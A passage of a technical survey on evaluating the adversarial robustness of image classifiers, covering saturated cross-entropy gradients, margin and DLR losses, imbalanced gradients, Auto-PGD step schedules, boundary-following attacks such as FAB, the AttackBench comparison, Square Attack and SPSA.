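| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
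| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also helped, bringing the count from ten to zero at $\beta=3$ and a batch size of 128. The proposed explanation resembles the one for single-step training. The attack is meant to increase the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs, while training reduces it, and training can do so by making the attack fail.

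Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for tasks with several classes. That conclusion is a little strong for CIFAR-10, where they found one unstable run in six at $\beta=1$ and none at $\beta=3$ or 6. To fix the instability, they monitor how well the attack converges and, when it does so badly, add random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. The repaired runs had an accuracy of 24.5% under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack, about the same as normal runs.

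Label smoothing, a still more ordinary technique, trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that it can also mask gradients and inflate estimates of robustness. The paper's attack uses directions from a surrogate network whose gradients are not masked, much as Papernot and colleagues did with their substitute. BPDA may help too. Athalye and colleagues note that it also works on networks that are already differentiable, where replacing a layer on the backward pass can give a more useful gradient than the true one.

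## Choosing the loss and the step size

PGD can also overestimate the robustness of a network whose gradients are usable. The evaluator chooses the loss that the attack maximizes and the size of its steps, and a poor choice of either can make it miss adversarial examples. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame such failures on two common defaults, the cross-entropy loss and a fixed step size.

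### Saturation

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct class. As the network becomes more confident, $p_y$ approaches 1 and every other $p_i$ approaches 0, so all the terms shrink. In exact arithmetic this would not hurt an L-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of each entry. But networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$.

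Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits $(120,\,10,\,5)$, the first for the correct class. The two wrong classes have probabilities of about $1.7\times10^{-48}$ and $1.1\times10^{-50}$. Both round to zero, $p_y$ rounds to 1, and the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD never moves. Dividing the logits by ten gives $(12,\,1,\,0.5)$. This doesn't change the network's decision on any image, but it raises the wrong classes' probabilities to about $1.7\times10^{-5}$ and $1.0\times10^{-5}$, so the gradient has a usable sign again.

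The first term of the gradient vanishes much earlier, once the correct class's logit leads by about 17 and $p_y$ rounds to 1. The attack then raises the wrong logits but does nothing to lower the correct one.

Croce and Hein demonstrated saturation on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images at a budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. At the original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone made the estimate far more accurate. On the full test set, the network's accuracy was 81.30% without an attack, 79.67% under an attack with cross-entropy, and 41.16% under an attack with a different loss. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a better attack than the default.

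### The margin and DLR losses

Even when the network is unsure, cross-entropy has another weakness. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas an attack succeeds when a wrong class becomes more probable than the correct one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two perturbed versions of one image in a ten-class problem. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the most probable wrong class has 20.24%, so the attack has failed, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% and a wrong class has 57.45%, so the attack has succeeded, but the loss is lower, at 1.057. With ten classes, any loss between 0.69 (a correct-class probability of one half) and 2.30 (one tenth) is compatible with either outcome.

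The Carlini-Wagner margin loss measures the right quantity directly:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y.$$

It is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Its gradient contains no probabilities and therefore does not saturate in the way cross-entropy does. For the three logits above, the loss is −110 before the division by ten and −11 after it. Croce and Hein object to this dependence on scale, since an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient. They propose the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

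$$L_{\text{DLR}}=\frac{L_{\text{margin}}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The example gives $-110/115\approx-0.957$ at the original scale and $-11/11.5\approx-0.957$ after the division. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right. For a chosen target class $t$, the targeted version is

$$L_{\text{DLR}}^{t}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

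Changing the loss had the largest effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Under attacks with the same automatic step-size rule, its accuracy was 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. The untargeted DLR loss reduced it to 0.49%, so almost all of the difference comes from changing the loss rather than from targeting.

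The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses a "modified DLR" loss that omits the denominator, leaving the margin loss. Attacks using cross-entropy had failed to reduce one network's accuracy to 0%, even at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other.

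Scale invariance could also help against defences that deliberately change the scale of the logits. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies the logits by a random positive factor. The predicted class stays the same, but the gap between the top classes fluctuates, which confuses black-box attackers who rely on scores. A ratio like DLR should cancel the factor if the attacker can see the probabilities of three classes, because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between the scaled logits.

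DLR is less clearly the better loss in ordinary cases. In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. But when Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 30 networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, the margin loss gave a lower accuracy than DLR on every one, usually by less than a point. DLR's main advantage is probably that it fails less badly on unusual networks.

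Cross-entropy is still useful against randomised defences. An adversarial example has to work each time the defence makes new random choices, so it helps to keep lowering the probability of the correct class after the first misclassification. Cross-entropy beat DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of randomised defences. All these losses assume that the defence only returns a label. A defence that can also reject inputs needs a loss that takes its detector into account.

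### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss can also mislead an attack. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. The attack can fail when these parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, as *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows with a toy example. The input is a single number, currently 0, which the attacker may change by up to 2 in either direction. The part that lowers the correct logit points towards +2 and is larger than the part that raises the wrong logit, which points towards −2. The attack therefore ends at +2, where the classifier is still right, and misses the adversarial example at −2.

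To measure this in a real network, they take the pixels where the two parts disagree and group them by which part is larger. They add up the absolute gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. Several defences had much higher ratios than either an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. On four such networks, PGD on the wrong logit alone was a stronger attack than PGD on the full margin loss.

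Their margin decomposition attack uses this by optimizing one part of the loss for the first 20 of its 100 steps and the full margin for the remaining 80. It alternates between the two parts from one restart to the next. Both stages begin with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and shrink it gradually to zero. The order matters somewhat, since putting the full margin first lowered the success rate on one network from 45.2% to 43.2%.

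Ma and colleagues attacked 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255. Margin decomposition reduced accuracy more than the strongest of four other untargeted attacks on all 17 networks, and by more than 2 percentage points on six. The accuracy of Adv-Interp, which was trained on interpolated images and labels, was 73.05% under PGD, 50.85% under the strongest of the four and 45.07% under margin decomposition.

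More computation helped little. On 1,000 images, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each left Adv-Interp with 70.70% accuracy, compared with 72.48% for ordinary PGD. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, weakened the attack on three of the four most affected networks. The networks also showed none of the usual signs of obfuscated gradients, so an evaluator could easily miss the problem.

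One cause is label smoothing. It trains the network to give all the wrong classes similar scores, which Ma and colleagues argue makes the gradients of those scores small. They trained the same architecture with and without it:

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

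Under PGD, label smoothing appeared to add almost 6 points to the adversarially trained network. Under the stronger attack, it added nothing.

### Attacking one class at a time

An untargeted margin loss follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. The attack may be unable to raise that class above the correct class within the perturbation budget, while another class that starts with a lower logit could overtake the correct class. A multi-targeted attack runs separately against each of several target classes $t$, replacing the highest wrong logit in the loss with $z_t$, and succeeds if any run produces an error. The target doesn't need the highest logit overall, because the network is wrong whenever $z_t$ exceeds the correct class's logit, $z_y$.

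On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack tries all nine wrong classes. For data with more classes, Croce and Hein use the nine with the highest logits on the clean image. At 100 steps each, that takes 900 gradient computations per image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave a lower accuracy than an untargeted DLR attack with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases, sometimes by a wide margin. The measured accuracy of one defence, feature scattering, fell from 48.96% to 37.29%. On MNIST, the targeted attack was more often slightly worse. The targeted attack also had more steps in total, but 100 restarts failed against imbalanced gradients, which suggests that the extra steps were not the main reason for its advantage.

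Switching targets also reduces the effect of imbalanced gradients. The multi-targeted versions of margin decomposition and DLR differed by at most 0.06 points on 13 of the 17 networks Ma and colleagues tested.

Targeting specific classes is not always enough to make an attack strong. A multi-targeted attack with the margin loss and a fixed step of 0.8/255 left Adv-Interp with 66.30% accuracy. Targeted DLR with an automatic step size left it with 37.53%, and multi-targeted margin decomposition left it with 37.54%. Margin decomposition also uses the margin loss, so the first attack was weak because of how it searched. Both stronger attacks started with a step of 16/255.

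### Fixed step sizes

If the step is too small, the attack can't use its whole budget. Ten steps of 0.01 move an input value by at most 0.10, a third of a 0.30 budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examines a case where PGD had seemed weaker than single-step FGSM against cybersecurity classifiers. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size grew and overtook FGSM at steps of 0.05 or more. The paper attributes the problem to normalised tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for images. The paper recommends setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, which seems too cautious because a value then reaches the edge of the allowed region only if every step moves it in the same direction.

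A step that is too large can make PGD jump back and forth over a peak in the loss. Suppose a pixel may lie between 0.40 and 0.60 and the loss is highest at 0.43. With a step of 0.06, PGD goes from 0.40 to 0.46 and back to 0.40 without reaching 0.43, whereas a step of 0.03 would land on it.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when PGD fails on an image, it often cycles through the same points. Because the step size is fixed and there is no momentum, PGD repeats the same moves once it returns to an earlier point. They stop the attack at the first repeated point, which gives exactly the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 steps. Across twelve networks, this saved between 2% and 96% of the gradient computations. The images that PGD did break typically took only two or three steps, so checking for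 success at every step also saves time.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, by Croce and Hein, starts with large steps and reduces them when progress slows. The evaluator sets only the number of iterations. For an L-infinity budget, one iteration is

$$u^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xL(x^k))\big),$$

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+0.75\,(u^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big).$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta$. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a momentum term, a quarter of the previous update. The initial $\eta$ is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed region, so a single ordinary step could move a pixel from one edge to the other.

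The algorithm considers reducing $\eta$ only at set checkpoints. Let $d_j$ be the length of the $j$th interval between checkpoints, as a fraction of all the iterations. The first is $d_1=0.22$, and each later one is 0.03 shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 0.06:

$$d_{j+1}=\max(0.06,\;d_j-0.03).$$

The second checkpoint is at $0.22+0.19=0.41$ and the third at $0.41+0.16=0.57$. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With 1,000 iterations, the first would be at 220. The long first interval leaves time to explore the region, and the shorter later ones let the search narrow down quickly.

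At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer of 22.
- The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles in which many steps raise the loss but only reverse decreases caused by other steps. After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and could shrink to a sixteenth of one brightness level after eight halvings.

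Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. The six versions used steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ or $2\varepsilon$, with or without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The fixed-step version that most often came out strongest used momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$. The average robust accuracies were:

| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
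|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Auto-PGD lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Moving from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by about 5.5 points, although roughly 2 of those points come from the Pang network alone. Auto-PGD beat even the best of the six versions for each network on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The exceptions were mainly networks on which a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of those networks are masked and that such large steps amount to an informed random search.

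Doldo and colleagues dispute Auto-PGD's advantage over fixed-step PGD. With cross-entropy, fixed-step PGD gave a lower accuracy on five of seven networks, in some cases by more than 10 points. However, for a network by Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35% under Auto-PGD, while Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% with the same loss and budget. Something probably weakened Auto-PGD in the newer comparison. The earlier figure is slightly lower than the 62.02% that Doldo and colleagues report under fixed-step PGD, so it would make Auto-PGD the stronger attack on this network.

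A third set of results suggests that the choice between them now matters little. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran both on 29 leading networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD gave a lower accuracy on 26 of the networks, by at most 0.41 points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes Auto-PGD with its original initial step and halving scheme.

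### Newer losses

Yu and colleagues address saturation by rescaling the logits. An earlier loss, MIFPE, divides them by the current gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. This turns the logits $(120,\,10,\,5)$ into about $(1.09,\,0.09,\,0.05)$, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.58 instead of 1. Yu and colleagues' version, T-MIFPE, also multiplies the logits by a factor $t$ that it recalculates at every step. While the network still classifies the input correctly, $t$ is the value that maximises $t(1-p_y)$, which makes the main part of the gradient as large as possible relative to rounding error.

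In tests with 100 steps per loss on 15 CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, T-MIFPE gave an accuracy 0.4 to 2.2 points lower than the best of cross-entropy, margin and DLR on 14 networks. The exception was the Atzmon network, where accuracy was 40.12% with T-MIFPE, 40.07% with the margin loss and 79.12% with cross-entropy. The factor that T-MIFPE adds to MIFPE contributed little, improving the result by at most 0.2 points.

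Yu and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's failures to floating-point error. This explanation fits the Atzmon network but is less convincing for networks that are not very confident. Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class has in the gradient. Near the decision boundary, where the gap between the top two logits is small, it concentrates the gradient on the highest-scoring wrong class, which may explain why rescaling helps. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations.

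Rescaling also left a large error in the robustness estimate for a network trained with max-margin adversarial training, one of the methods that Ma and colleagues found to cause imbalanced gradients. The network's accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE, compared with 39.76% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks.

Xie and colleagues define the margin using probabilities instead of logits, as $\max_{i\neq y}p_i-p_y$. The gradient of this loss depends on every class, but it shifts weight towards the most probable wrong class as the attack progresses. Attacks with this loss reduced accuracy further than attacks with cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss on all 29 networks, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The average gain was 1.22 points on ImageNet and mostly around 0.2 on CIFAR-10, so the loss seems most useful when there are many classes. Using it in place of the logit margin in margin decomposition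 produced an attack up to 0.22 points stronger than the best other single attack.

The probability margin still saturates. With the logits $(120,\,10,\,5)$, it is exactly −1 and its gradient, like that of cross-entropy, is zero. This may never happen with the top leaderboard networks, but anyone evaluating an unfamiliar defence should also run an attack with a logit-based loss.

Liu and colleagues also aim for a large difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the correct-class probability, but in stages. The first stage only lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages use a ratio that widens the difference while pushing down the second-highest probability, then the third-highest, and so on. Liu and colleagues report a stronger attack than earlier methods for the same or less computation. The first stage has the same weakness on an overconfident network, because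 the gradient of a probability that has rounded to 1 is also zero.

### Newer step rules

Some newer rules change the direction of the steps as well as their size. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient, which combines each new gradient with the previous search direction. It had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 networks. Auto Conjugate Gradient often switched from one wrong class to another during the search, while Auto-PGD rarely did, which fits the evidence for attacking several targets. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the attack's direction and step size to put more distance between successive points. This made the attack stronger, especially on ImageNet networks.

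In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain why constant signed steps are unstable. Taking the sign of a gradient entry $g_i$ is the same as dividing it by $|g_i|$, so a signed step of size $\alpha$ is an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha/|g_i|$. Near a peak the gradient shrinks, so this effective step grows when it should shrink. Their rule prevents the multiplier for any pixel from increasing, and also reduces the overall step in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ at iteration $t$.

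This evidence for decaying the step size comes from transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and tests it on another. The success rate of an iterative signed attack fell from 37.1% after 2 iterations to 15.5% after 20. Overfitting to the first network could explain part of that fall, and it cannot happen in a white-box attack. A white-box evaluator who checks for success after every iteration also keeps any success found early, so decaying the step size is likely to help less in that setting.

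## Attacks that follow the decision boundary or use no gradient

PGD and its refinements start close to the clean image and follow the gradients there. When those gradients are useless, an evaluator can instead compute gradients at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the network's highest score, or use an attack that needs no gradients.

### Minimum-norm attacks

Attacks that work near the boundary usually look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The Carlini-Wagner attack, published in 2016, was long the standard one for the L2 norm. It minimises

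$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i,\;0\big),$$

where the logits are those of the perturbed image. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second stays positive until the network makes an error. The right weight $c$ differs from image to image, so the attacker has to repeat the whole optimisation with several values.

Decoupling direction and norm (DDN), by Rony and colleagues, doesn't use $c$. It takes only the direction of each step from the gradient, then places the image on a sphere around the clean one. The sphere shrinks if the current image is already adversarial and grows if it isn't.

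### Walking along the boundary

The Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN both approach the decision boundary from the clean image. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts on the other side of the boundary, from an input that the network already misclassifies, which can be a real image of another class. A binary search of up to ten steps between this input and the clean image finds a point on the boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the clean image.

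Let $\tilde x$ be the current point, $m(\tilde x)$ its margin and $b$ the gradient of the margin at that point. The attack chooses the step $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|x-\tilde x-\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad b^{\top}\delta=-m(\tilde x),\quad \|\delta\|_2^2\le r,\quad 0\le\tilde x+\delta\le 1.$$

The objective is the distance between the clean image $x$ and the point reached by the step. The first constraint puts that point on the boundary, treating the boundary as flat. The second limits the step to a trust region, a neighbourhood in which this approximation should be good enough. The third keeps the pixel values valid.

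Suppose an input has two pixels and the boundary is the line $x_1+x_2=1$. The clean point is $(0.3,\,0.3)$, and the binary search has ended at $(0.9,\,0.1)$. The margin there is zero, so the first constraint allows only steps along the line. With $r=0.02$, the longest such step towards the clean point is $(-0.1,\,0.1)$.

| Step | Point | L2 distance to the clean point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.632 |
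| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.510 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.400 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.316 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.283 |

At $(0.5,\,0.5)$ any further step along the line would increase the distance, so the attack stops. A real network's boundary is curved, so each step ends slightly off it. The margin at the new point is then not quite zero, and the first constraint corrects the error at the next step.

Gradients are more likely to be reliable on the boundary than at the clean image. The two leading classes have equal probability there, so the network cannot be overconfident in the correct one. This does not help against masking caused by rounding the input, because the gradient is zero next to the boundary too, and the attacker still needs BPDA.

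Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on six networks with 1,000 images each. They tuned every competing attack, trying up to 96 settings for Carlini-Wagner. The table shows accuracy at a fixed L-infinity budget and the median L2 perturbation. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack on both measures.

| Network | PGD | Boundary walk, L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Boundary walk, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
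| MNIST, adversarially trained | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

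The gains varied widely between networks. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the boundary walk barely improved on the older attacks. The 14-point gain on ResNet-50 came at a budget of 0.0006, about a seventh of one brightness level. At any ordinary budget, PGD would easily break an undefended network. The most important result is for the adversarially trained MNIST network, where Carlini-Wagner overestimated the median perturbation almost threefold, though DDN had already removed most of that error.

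The L2 version came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred. These counts assume the best settings for each query limit, so the attacks would need more queries in practice. The boundary walk seems easier to tune. Changing its trust region a hundredfold in either direction reduced performance by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold change in Carlini-Wagner's learning rate reduced it by almost 50%.

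### FAB

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, also treats the boundary as locally flat, but it starts at the clean image and has no step size. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the boundary between the correct class $y$ and each other class $i$ by a plane. The L2 distance from the current point to that plane is

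$$d_i=\frac{|z_i-z_y|}{\|\nabla z_i-\nabla z_y\|_2}.$$

FAB picks the nearest plane and projects both the current point and the clean image onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, with a weight of at most 0.1 on the clean image's projection, which keeps the search near the clean image. On small images, FAB overshoots the plane by 5% to make sure it crosses the true boundary. Whenever the network misclassifies the new point, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the clean image and continues.

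In the two-pixel example, the plane matches the boundary exactly. The first step goes from the clean image at $(0.3,\,0.3)$ past the boundary to $(0.51,\,0.51)$, a distance of 0.297. Moving back gives $(0.489,\,0.489)$, which the network classifies correctly. The next step lands at about $(0.501,\,0.501)$, which is 0.284 from the clean image. A short search along the line to the clean image then removes most of the remaining overshoot.

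Multiplying all logits by a constant scales the top and bottom of $d_i$ by the same factor, so the saturation that can stop PGD does not affect FAB. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million reduced the accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB left 0.3% on the original network.

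On six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each, FAB and PGD were nearly equal in L-infinity, with average robust accuracies of 45.5% and 46.1%. FAB was stronger in L2, where average robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB and 44.9% under PGD. PGD was slightly stronger in both norms on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for PGD. FAB also needs the gradient of every logit, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes, so a targeted version considers only one wrong class at a time. But one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093 seconds, while PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds for five budgets. PGD therefore took about 6,400 seconds per budget and would have been faster than FAB for a single budget.

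### Which attack gives the most for its computation

Papers that introduce an attack usually choose their own networks, settings and computing limits for the comparison. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, giving each implementation the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

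To score an attack, they draw the curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. They also draw an ideal curve, using the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. If $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the ideal curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ the areas under the attack's curve and the ideal one, the score is

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

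For example, with $\rho=0.9$, $\varepsilon_0=10$, $A=4.5$ and $A^*=4$, the score is $4.5/5$, or 90%. The comparison includes fixed-budget attacks like Auto-PGD by searching over ten budgets, which share the 2,000 passes.

In L2, DDN came first on both datasets, though Auto-PGD also scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10. In L-infinity, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10, and the targeted version led on ImageNet with 99.2%. Auto-PGD would probably do even better for an evaluator with one fixed budget, who could use all 2,000 passes on it.

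Running times are harder to compare because they depend heavily on the code. On one CIFAR-10 network, the original code for Auto-PGD's L2 attack took 709 seconds and scored 96.0%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, took 277 seconds and scored 95.7%. DDN took 278 seconds and scored 96.6%. Most of DDN's apparent speed advantage therefore came from differences in the code.

Implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet in L-infinity, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib defaults to the DLR loss. On CIFAR-10 in L1, the original scored 90.9%, but a third library's version scored 26% because it used five random starts and ran out of passes before trying smaller perturbation budgets.

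The same problem explains why the Brendel attack finished near the bottom, so its ranking is not evidence against the method. On four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, it made almost no backward passes in L2, which means it hardly ran. On the undefended network, its success rate was 5.4%, about the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

FAB scored 96% to 97% in L2 on three of the CIFAR-10 networks but only 1% on a fourth, k-Winners-Take-All. That network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output changes abruptly and FAB's flat approximation to the boundary is misleading. Auto-PGD scored up to 96% on the same network. However, the low scores are not very meaningful. One faulty implementation made a single forward pass per image and still scored between 56% and 71% in L2, although the formula should have given it about zero. The ranking of the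 top attacks is more trustworthy because those attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

AttackBench's results support trying DDN first for L2 and Auto-PGD first for L-infinity, at least among attacks published by early 2024. The benchmark predates several newer losses and step rules. No attack matched the ideal curve on every network, which is a reason to combine several attacks, as standard batteries do by including FAB and Square Attack.

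### Square Attack

An attacker who sees only the class scores can still search at random. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed for this setting, works as follows for an L-infinity budget:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
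3. For each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
4. Query the network. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network makes an error or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as Auto-PGD reduces its step size. The first squares cover 5% of the image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the squares start 7 pixels wide and shrink to 1 pixel after 2,000 queries. The L2 version moves part of the perturbation from one square window to another, because the L2 limit applies to the whole image and enlarging the perturbation in one place leaves less for the rest.

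Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks because the networks' filters respond to small square patches. On an undefended ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the attack needed 73 queries on average. The average rose to 339 when the attack changed the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square, and to 401 when each of those pixels also got its own random sign.

On three undefended ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 0.05, successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network, and the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. Robust networks require far more queries. For two adversarially trained MNIST networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 runs of 20,000 queries, for a total of up to a million queries per image. The attack left 88.25% accuracy on one network, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack, and 92.58% on the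 other, compared with 93.33% for the previous best attack.

Square Attack is most useful when gradients are masked. The MNIST network on which Carlini-Wagner did so badly was trained against L-infinity perturbations, and its gradients are a poor guide for finding L2 perturbations. At an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD left 69.2% accuracy with one start and 36.0% with 100 starts. A single run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries left 2.4%.

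### Estimating the gradient from scores

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, uses scores to estimate a gradient and then follows it as PGD would. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, draw $n$ random directions $v_1,\dots,v_n$, each a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per input value. If $m$ is the margin and $h$ a small distance, the estimate is

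$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m(x+hv_i)-m(x-hv_i)}{2h}\,v_i.$$

The attack steps against $\hat g$ to lower the margin and projects back onto the allowed region.

The toy network from earlier has the margin $4x_1-6x_2-0.5$. At $(0.5,\,0.2)$ with $h=0.01$, the direction $(1,\,1)$ gives margins of 0.28 and 0.32, so the gradient estimate is $(-2,\,-2)$. The direction $(1,\,-1)$ gives margins of 0.40 and 0.20, so the estimate is $(10,\,-10)$. The average of the two estimates is $(4,\,-6)$, the exact gradient.

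If the defender rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, all four queries return the same margin and the estimate is zero. With $h=0.06$, the queries cross the rounding steps and the average becomes about $(6.7,\,-10)$. This estimate is too long but points in exactly the right direction. SPSA can defeat the rounding without any stand-in because the attacker can choose a larger distance over which to measure differences, whereas exact gradients describe only an infinitely small neighbourhood.

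Each estimate takes $2n$ queries. Two directions were enough in two dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the estimate for each value picks up noise from all the others. If every entry of the gradient has the same magnitude, reducing that noise to the size of the entry itself takes about 3,000 directions, or 6,000 queries. An attack can use much rougher estimates, because it only needs the margin to fall overall.

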